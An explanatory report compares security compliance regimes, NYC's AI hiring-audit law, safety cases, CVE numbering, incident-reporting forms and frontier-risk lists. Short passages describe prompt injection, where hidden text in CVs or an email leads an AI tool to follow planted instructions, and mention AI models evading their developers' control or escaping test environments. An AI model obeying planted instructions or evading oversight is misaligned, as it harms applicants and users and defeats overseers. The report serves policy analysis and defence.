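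| Under-defined process: the rule leaves out necessary steps | 27 | 29 | 20 | Utilities must install software patches but need not test them away from live equipment first (NERC) |
| Ambiguous specification: readers can interpret the rule differently | 14 | 10 | 0 | Someone must review access policy after a "significant change", but the rule defines neither the change nor the reviewer (IRS) |
| Total | 81 | 46 | 21 | |

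Some of the rules could make an organisation less secure than if it had used its own judgement. The IRS required users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their computers. Two sections of PCI DSS added audit checks only for companies that had installed certain optional protections, such as automated monitoring. A company worried about fines could avoid these checks by not installing the protections.

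The researchers considered the NERC standard the strongest of the three and the IRS document the weakest. The NERC standard had the fewest issues and the IRS document the most, but the NERC standard has only 79 controls to the IRS document's 309, so both have about one issue for every four controls. PCI DSS has about one for every 18. This comparison is also rough, because the documents divide their requirements so differently.

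### What the experts confirmed and how the owners responded

The researchers asked four experts to assess 49 of the issues. The two who judged the IRS issues worked for New York City Cyber Command, which oversees security for the city's agencies. A third came from an organisation that belongs to the PCI standards council, and the fourth had helped write many of the NERC standards. For each issue, an expert could confirm having seen the problem in practice, call it plausible, or reject it.

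| Standard | Assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The evidence is therefore much stronger for the IRS and PCI documents than for NERC's. The researchers read CIP 007-6 on its own, and the NERC expert explained that other standards in the same family fill some of the gaps. We also can't assume that experts would confirm a similar share of the other 99 issues, because the researchers gave them most of the serious ones. But the experts may have been too lenient, since their jobs depended on these standards.

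One of the rejected issues was that the IRS rules left the names of a taxpayer's spouse and children unprotected. The city's experts rejected it because the city encrypts whole tax records, but an agency that did only what the IRS required might still have the problem.

The researchers' approach assumes that people treat standards as checklists. NIST told them this was never the intention, but all four experts had seen auditors work through the documents line by line.

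The researchers found no established way to report the problems. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies. US-CERT and MITRE, which help to run the public register of software flaws, said that a flaw in a compliance document didn't qualify. The PCI council responded best. The version of PCI DSS the researchers had read protected only the part of the network that held card data, and they report that the council extended the next version to the whole network. The NERC expert promised to raise the researchers' recommendations with future working groups, but the next revision was years away.

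### Working beyond the rules and under them

Many organisations know that the standards they follow have gaps. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 security professionals in American sectors such as healthcare, finance and government. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added protections that the rules did not require, such as multi-factor authentication. Only ten thought compliance was enough for even baseline security.

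Organisations often added these measures after an attack or on the advice of outside experts, and sometimes because an executive without technical knowledge asked for them. Participants thought most of the measures helped, but they also described unproven products and tools that produced too much information to use. The survey relied partly on the researchers' contacts and didn't measure whether the extra protections prevented attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the low opinion of compliance may also reflect organisations that followed the rules badly.

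Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, interviewed 22 people who had drafted, followed or audited NERC's standards. All of them valued the standards as a baseline for security, but they described problems at every stage.

Seventeen participants said drafting was slow because so many organisations have to agree. One drafter said a standard could take two to four years to come into force. Others pointed out that the drafters are volunteers with full-time jobs. Slow revision matters most when a rule is very specific. For example, NERC requires passwords of at least eight characters with three types of character, and one participant complained that this rules out the longer, simpler passphrases that security experts now recommend.

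Following the rules also takes time away from other security work. Utilities have to check for new patches every 35 days and document the result. Fourteen participants complained that the standards allow no errors, and one said a utility that got 99.9% of its patches right would still be non-compliant. One participant knew a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, and ten thought the security gained from preparing for audits was not worth the effort. Sixteen participants said some auditors came from office IT and did not understand power equipment, which can be dangerous to turn off for an update.

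NERC's newer standards avoid some of these problems by stating what a utility must achieve and letting it choose the method. Large utilities tend to like this freedom, but small ones often lack the staff to design their own solutions and want exact instructions. Six participants added that open-ended rules lead to arguments with auditors over what counts as compliance. Sahin and colleagues propose a compromise in which the standard sets the outcome and optional detailed steps show one way to reach it. That would help small utilities, but the optional steps could easily become a checklist that everybody follows.

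These are opinions, mostly from people who have to comply and so have an interest in lighter audits. Even so, 17 of the 22 considered fines essential, and 12 thought existing penalties did too little to deter violations.

### Evidence that compliance goes with better security

Some evidence also favours compliance. Sahin and colleagues cite earlier research that found NERC's standards had reduced many cyber risks and spread basic good practice among utilities. The broadest data come from *The State of Noncompliance in Cyber Risk Management*, which the research firm Cyentia produced with RiskRecon, a security ratings business owned by Mastercard. It used RiskRecon's scans of tens of thousands of organisations to look for signs of non-compliance with nine standards, including PCI DSS and ISO 27001. Organisations that failed more checks also had more high-risk security flaws per host (roughly,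 per networked computer).

The correlation between compliance and security is a good reason to treat failed checks as a warning, but it doesn't show that compliance causes security. RiskRecon scans organisations from the outside for flaws, and Cyentia matched those flaws to the requirements of each standard. An unpatched server can count as both a failed compliance check and a security flaw, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. The scans also can't show whether a company had tried to follow a standard.

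Good security staff could produce the same pattern even if compliance did nothing. Suppose 100 companies have strong security teams and average two serious flaws each, while another 100 have weak teams and average ten, whether or not they comply with a standard. If 80 of the strong companies and 20 of the weak ones comply, the compliant companies average 3.6 flaws and the others 8.4. Compliance would appear to more than halve the number of flaws, although it has no effect.

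Cyentia also found that between 99.4% and 100% of organisations, depending on the standard, had at least one finding that put them at risk of non-compliance. Its data therefore compare organisations that fail a few checks with those that fail many, and provide very little evidence about those that fully comply. A better test would compare companies before and after a standard became compulsory, as the IFRS studies did, and count successful attacks as well as flaws.

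RiskRecon has a commercial interest in showing that its scans reveal real risk, but the correlation could still be real, and it fits the NERC participants' view that standards provide a useful baseline. The evidence is stronger for using a standard to catch neglected basics than for treating a pass as proof of safety.

### New York City's hiring audits

Some of these problems have already arisen with an AI law, New York City's Local Law 144. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software must pay an independent auditor to test it every year, publish the results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify applicants. But the law doesn't set a pass mark, so an employer whose software does badly can still comply by publishing the results.

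Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each as if they were applying for a job. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of these employers were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers might behave differently.

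The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some might not have used such software, and others might have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Others might have sent the notice by email or hidden the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest should have. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

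The published audits look suspiciously good. Of 386 ratios comparing groups' results, only nine fell below the 0.8 rule of thumb. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

The law gives employers with bad audit results a reason to hide them, even though applicants most need to see those results. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost more, and the published audit would give the plaintiff evidence. Even the published audits left out a fifth of the ratios, because the city's rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

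At first the city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants rarely know that software has scored them. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A summary on 100 Percent Bronx (2025) explains that city officials had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

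*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT services company, gives some of the audit's figures. The city had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The auditors also made 12 test calls to the city's complaints line, and operators sent only three to the right place.

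The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency now has more money and staff, and a more aggressive commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. Better inspections should catch more employers that failed to publish a required audit, but they will not add a pass mark to the law or clarify which tools it covers.

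### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tests

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers how an organisation manages its AI, so the auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the policies. The organisation must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct the failures it finds. These checks provide useful evidence, because a company that can't name who is responsible for its hiring tool is unlikely to notice when the tool goes wrong.

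A customer could easily miss the certificate's limits. The organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it might include its customer service chatbot and leave out recruitment. It can also leave out some of the standard's 38 controls if it gives a reason.

Suppose an employer's own policy requires a yearly bias test and someone to review the results. The test shows a ratio of 0.7, the reviewer decides that the difference reflects applicants' experience, and the employer records the decision. An auditor might question the reasoning, but the records would show that the employer followed its policy. Another employer with a fairer tool but poor records could fail the audit. Customers who want to know whether a tool discriminates should therefore ask for its test results as well as the certificate.

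### Safety cases as an alternative

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them, and AI researchers proposed them for advanced models before companies began to adopt them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

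A safety case for the CV tool might start with the claim that no more than five in every 1,000 doctored CVs will lead to an interview. The employer would break this claim into steps and test each one. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 doctored CVs, the filter for hidden text misses 20, the model follows the hidden instructions in ten of those, and recruiters catch eight of the ten. Two doctored CVs then lead to an interview, which is within the limit of five, so the evidence supports the claim.

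A checklist might ask only whether the employer has a filter and whether a person reads the applications. The employer could truthfully answer yes to both even if the filter missed 400 of the 1,000 doctored CVs. If the rates for the later steps stayed the same, 40 would lead to interviews, eight times the limit. The safety case also gives a reviewer something to dispute, such as whether recruiters would still spot 80% of the doctored CVs if the tool had ranked them first, or whether applicants would find a trick that the test did not include.

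A safety argument has to change as the system's use changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment before staff use them, and also has to guard against misuse after public release. Evidence that a model can't escape from a test environment would not show that the public can use it safely.

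OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Engineers can often calculate how a pipe will fail, whereas AI developers have to infer how a model will behave from tests, and the model may meet situations that nobody tested.

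Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe. They had missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. A company that writes the safety case for its own model has similar reasons to want a favourable answer, so an independent reviewer needs the skill to challenge the argument and the power to stop the work.

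A list of risks is still useful to that reviewer, because a persuasive argument about prompt injection could distract them from noticing that there is no argument about discrimination. The reviewer would use the list to decide what to ask about and the tests to find the answers.

### One checklist or many

Satisfying many checklists takes staff time. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues in 2020 had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance. New York City's compliance team and several technicians similarly spent about four months preparing for a single IRS inspection. Replacing several such inspections with one would save time, but NERC's participants described heavy burdens from a single family of standards, so having fewer documents would not help much if auditors still demanded the same amount of evidence.

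Mistakes in a shared checklist spread to everyone who uses it. Stevens and colleagues found 81 issues in the IRS's rules, 40 of them in the technical part, which the IRS had copied from older editions of NIST's SP 800-53. NIST had since updated its catalogue twice, but the IRS's rules did not include the corrections.

Suppose 100 companies are split evenly among five checklists, each of which overlooks a different attack. Each attack would succeed against 20 companies. If all 100 companies used the same checklist, only one of the attacks would work, but it would work against all of them. Each company has one attack it can't stop in either case, but an attacker who finds the flaw in the common checklist can do five times as much damage. But one correction would also protect all 100 companies, if they adopted the new edition promptly. That makes it important for the owner of a common checklist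 to accept reports of mistakes and act on them, as the PCI council did and the IRS did not.

Changing the number of checklists does not fix weak enforcement either. New York City had one law, one definition and one responsible agency, yet most employers published nothing. The accounting studies similarly found the largest gains where governments had both changed the rules and strengthened inspections.

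Stricter enforcement can also backfire if it punishes companies for problems they report themselves. NERC can fine a utility up to $1 million a day, even for a problem the utility found and reported. The expert who helped write its standards thought this discouraged utilities from looking for weaknesses and sharing what they learned. He suggested ending fines for self-reported problems. An AI regulator could likewise waive fines for developers that disclose a failed test and fix the cause, and focus its inspectors on testing systems whose developers report no problems.

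## Parts that have been made common: identifiers, incident reports and severe risks

People in several fields have agreed on a common core and left the rest to competing schemes. The common parts include identification numbers for software flaws, criteria for evaluating products, a form for reporting AI incidents and, to some extent, a short list of the worst AI risks. Different bodies maintain them, and each has had its own problems.

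### One number for each software flaw

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that let an attacker steal data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft gave the flaw the number CVE-2025-32711. One analyst might file it under prompt injection and another under data leakage, and they might disagree about its severity, but they can tell from the number that they are discussing the same flaw.

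Such numbers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which MITRE has run since 1999. Before then, makers of security scanners used their own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether the scanners had found two different flaws or the same one. Today hundreds of numbering authorities, many of them software companies, assign the numbers. A "root" organisation, such as MITRE, trains and supervises each authority.

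The US government's National Vulnerability Database and the company that made the software can use the common number for a flaw and still give it different severity scores. Because both scores are tied to the same number, a customer can see the disagreement and decide which score to believe.

Numbering authorities still need a rule about what counts as one flaw, and some have put several under a single number. If a number covers three flaws and attackers are exploiting only one, a company that reads a warning about that number can't tell which flaw to fix first. In September 2026 the CVE Board (2026) reaffirmed that separate flaws should have separate numbers. It planned to change "should" to "must" in the rules and to draw up penalties for authorities that break them, including possible removal.

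The board noted that AI is adding to the number of flaws that numbering authorities have to handle. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026 and expected 96,000 by the end of the year.

### The funding scare of April 2025

The US government has always been the CVE programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire and the government had not renewed it. For about a day the programme seemed likely to shut down. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors it, then extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*.

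Existing CVE numbers would have survived a shutdown, but people might soon have had no common way to refer to new flaws. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) reported that an officer of the CVE Foundation said defenders would be at a "massive disadvantage" without the programme. Board members had just set up the foundation to find the programme a more independent home, so he had an interest in saying this, but others also prepared for a disruption. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of numbers in case the system faltered.

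The programme's funding now looks more secure. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and CSO Online's sources say the programme has become a protected item in CISA's budget. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) heard that there would be no "funding cliff" in March, when the extension ran out. However, a board member who asked to see the contract again was refused, so even the programme's advisers can't check how long the funding will last.

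There is less agreement on who should run the programme. In September 2025 CISA argued that it should remain in charge because splitting or privatising the programme would erode trust. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a global catalogue that several governments would fund and govern together. So far the work has been divided. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a root in November 2025 and by the following summer supervised 20 numbering authorities, eight of which had moved from MITRE.

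One of those that moved was DIVD, a Dutch group that reports security flaws. It explained in *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* that it had a good relationship with MITRE but thought the work too important to depend on one organisation in one country. But the programme still had a single sponsor, the US agency CISA, in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026).

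Several organisations can share the work of one numbering system, as long as they don't give the same flaw two numbers. Separate systems would protect better against a shutdown, but the same flaw could again have several numbers. CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. If the EU made this change and ENISA's numbers differed from CVE's, companies would need a crosswalk between them. ENISA's existing database avoids this by using CVE numbers.

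### Hacker groups with several names

Security companies, however, have kept separate schemes for naming hacker groups. Microsoft calls one Russian group Midnight Blizzard, while CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear and others call it APT29. A customer who reads reports from two companies may think that two groups are attacking.

In June 2025 the two companies began to publish a table that matches their names for threat groups. CrowdStrike (2025) said analysts had already matched more than 80 groups. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* said the effort was "not about creating a single naming standard". According to CrowdStrike, a working group led by the two companies will keep the table up to date.

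A hacker group is harder to number than a software flaw. Researchers can examine the flawed code, but they have to infer that a group exists from attacks that share tools, servers or targets. One company might attribute ten attacks to a single group, while another, with evidence from different customers, might divide them between two. The first company's name for the group then has no exact equivalent in the second company's list, and a compulsory common name would hide their disagreement about who carried out the attacks.

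New names kept appearing despite the table. Google had agreed to contribute to it, but in July 2026 introduced a new naming scheme of its own, under which APT29 became Ice Relic. CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion* described this as one more system for security teams to learn. The scheme did reduce confusion within Google, because it replaced two that had developed separately. Google also kept the old names searchable and preserved its links to other companies' names.

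Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) warns that the groups different companies track can rarely be compared exactly, because no two organisations see the same attacks. The matches therefore call for some caution. CrowdStrike says the mapping helps defenders decide faster and with more confidence, but its announcement gives no measurements.

A flaw in one product or a particular accident is specific enough to have a shared number, and the AI Incident Database already numbers the incidents it collects. With a category like "loss of control", as with a hacker group, people have to judge what belongs in it. Crosswalks are probably the better tool for categories.

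### How security criteria merged and recognition narrowed

Governments went further when they merged their criteria for evaluating the security of computer products. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the criteria known as the Orange Book. Its higher classes required both more security features and stronger evidence that they worked. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria in 1991 that rated features and evidence separately, and Canada issued its own in 1993. A company selling an operating system in all these markets could need three evaluations.

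The governments began combining their criteria in 1993 and published the first version of the Common Criteria in 1996. The Common Criteria became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, in 1999. They supply a catalogue of security requirements and seven levels of assurance, which describe how thoroughly evaluators check a product, but they do not set the requirements for any particular product. For firewalls, for example, a group of buyers can write a "protection profile" with the requirements for all firewalls, and a manufacturer writes a "security target" with the claims it makes for its own.

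In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept one another's certificates up to level four, and more countries joined later. A manufacturer could then pay for one evaluation and use the certificate in every member country.

But the level showed how carefully evaluators had checked a product's claims, which could be modest. Windows 2000 received a level-four certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed its users were "non-hostile and well-managed". The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out the next year that the certificate gave buyers little information about a computer connected to the internet.

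Manufacturers could also write their own security targets, and laboratories had some freedom to choose their methods, so two level-four certificates might reflect different claims and tests. Evaluations at the higher levels took so long that a product could be out of date by the time it passed.

In 2014 the member countries narrowed what they would recognise. They now accept evaluations above level two only if the certificate follows a collaborative protection profile. Experts from several countries write each profile for one type of product, along with the tests that evaluators should carry out. If a German laboratory certifies a product at level four without such a profile, the other members need to recognise it only at level two.

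A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise one another's certificates at higher levels. The EU has since set up its own scheme, also based on the Common Criteria, which has applied since February 2025. Mutual recognition therefore went furthest between countries that already cooperated closely or had agreed on tests. AI auditors in different countries would probably also need common tests before accepting each other's grades.

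### A common form for AI incidents

The OECD has tried to create a common form for reporting AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible fields from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incident monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they thought important.

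Only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory. A person reporting an incident must give a title, a description, supporting material and some information about themselves, and state how the AI system was involved, how severe the incident was and what type of harm it caused. The optional fields include the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed or used it.

An applicant who learned that hidden text in rivals' CVs had fooled a hiring tool could therefore file a complete report without naming the tool or the employer. This is sensible if the aim is to let anybody report, because an applicant may not know which software the employer used. But if the employer reported the same case and both reports left out the name and the date, nobody could easily tell that they described one incident. Making the country optional is especially odd, because it was one of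 the ten fields that recurred across the four sources.

The framework also records events that have not yet caused harm but plausibly could, which the OECD calls hazards. The form has five degrees of severity, from hazard to disaster. The person filing the report picks the degree, so two people may rate the same event differently.

Perset and colleagues leave countries free to make more fields compulsory and to decide how to respond to reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and lists other decisions a government must make: who has to report and to whom, whether reporters can stay anonymous, how to enforce the duty, and what happens after a report arrives. Countries could agree on every field in the OECD's form and still receive very different reports if one compels developers to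 file them and another relies on voluntary reports.

The OECD intends the framework for governments, national authorities and others in any country. It planned to test the framework in its own AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news reports and was to start accepting reports from the public. The European Commission said it wanted its 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents under the AI Act to fit with the framework. No government appears to have made the OECD's form compulsory. Perset and colleagues asked national authorities to test it, and argued that countries should agree on a form now because aligning their systems later would cost more. The four American agencies' trouble with their security rules supports that argument.

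### Short lists of severe risks

In July 2026 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation, republished a Forbes article, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). It claims that the major powers are beginning to agree on four dangers that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, and AI systems that people can't control. GCSP says the views are the author's own, although its director, Thomas Greminger, welcomed the report behind the article, according to GCSP's *Speech* (2026).

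That report is the Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026). In *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), ICT4Peace, a partner in the report's launch, describes the approaches of the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as increasingly complementary.

The easiest way to test the claim is to read the lists themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful models to show they comply with the AI Act. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for frontier risks in July 2025.

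| Risk | EU code | California and New York | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, if a model evades its developer's or user's control | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | No | Yes |

All four documents include weapons and loss of control. They differ more on cyberattacks, because the American definitions would not cover a criminal who uses a model as an assistant and directs every step. The two American states' lists omit manipulation, the article's fourth danger. On that point the European and Chinese lists are closer to each other than either is to California's.

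The overlap is also weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be, because New York largely copied California, and the people who write these documents read the same research and often attend the same meetings. The Chinese framework comes from a laboratory and a consultancy, so it shows what some Chinese experts think more than what the government will enforce. GCSP's article also cites a framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260, which is closer to the state, but that framework is not law either.

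The best evidence that the two governments agree is narrower. According to the article, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

### Same names, different thresholds

Governments can use the same name for a risk and still disagree about when to act on it. The EU and the two American states already differ widely on this.

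| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training, above which the rules normally apply | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | No fixed figure; developers define their own risk levels | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

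A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally fall under the EU's rules for the most powerful models but not under either American law. GCSP's article proposes a common threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, which would require the EU to raise its own at least tenfold. It says South Korea and TC260 already use reference points near 10²⁶. According to the article, governments would need to review the threshold as algorithms improve, because developers could then build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

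If a criminal used a model's advice to make a chemical weapon and killed 40 people, a developer that follows the EU code would have to report the deaths within ten days. The attack would fall below California's 50-person threshold, so the developer might have no duty to report it there, even though the risk is on both lists.

The rules on stolen models also differ. California's law requires developers to report the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if the theft leads to death or injury, although GCSP's article lists such theft among the incidents they must report. The EU code also covers serious security breaches that have not yet hurt anybody. A government that wanted early warning would prefer the European rule, because by the time a stolen model has injured someone, it is probably too late to recover it.

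Governments also differ over testing before release. A June 2026 US executive order asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, and it rejected compulsory licensing. The EU legally requires evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models. The article treats both as signs of a shared instinct, but developers can decline to join the American scheme.

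The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed compact would cover only the most severe risks, with shared definitions and incident reporting, and leave the rest of AI regulation to each country. Shared names would be a useful start, because officials could exchange reports and test results under the same headings. Members would still have to agree on what a test result means. One country might restrict a model if it gives a beginner more help making a pathogen than a search engine would, while another might restrict it only if it gives a trained biologist such help. A model that gave such help only to beginners would be considered too dangerous to release in the first country but would be legal to sell in the second.
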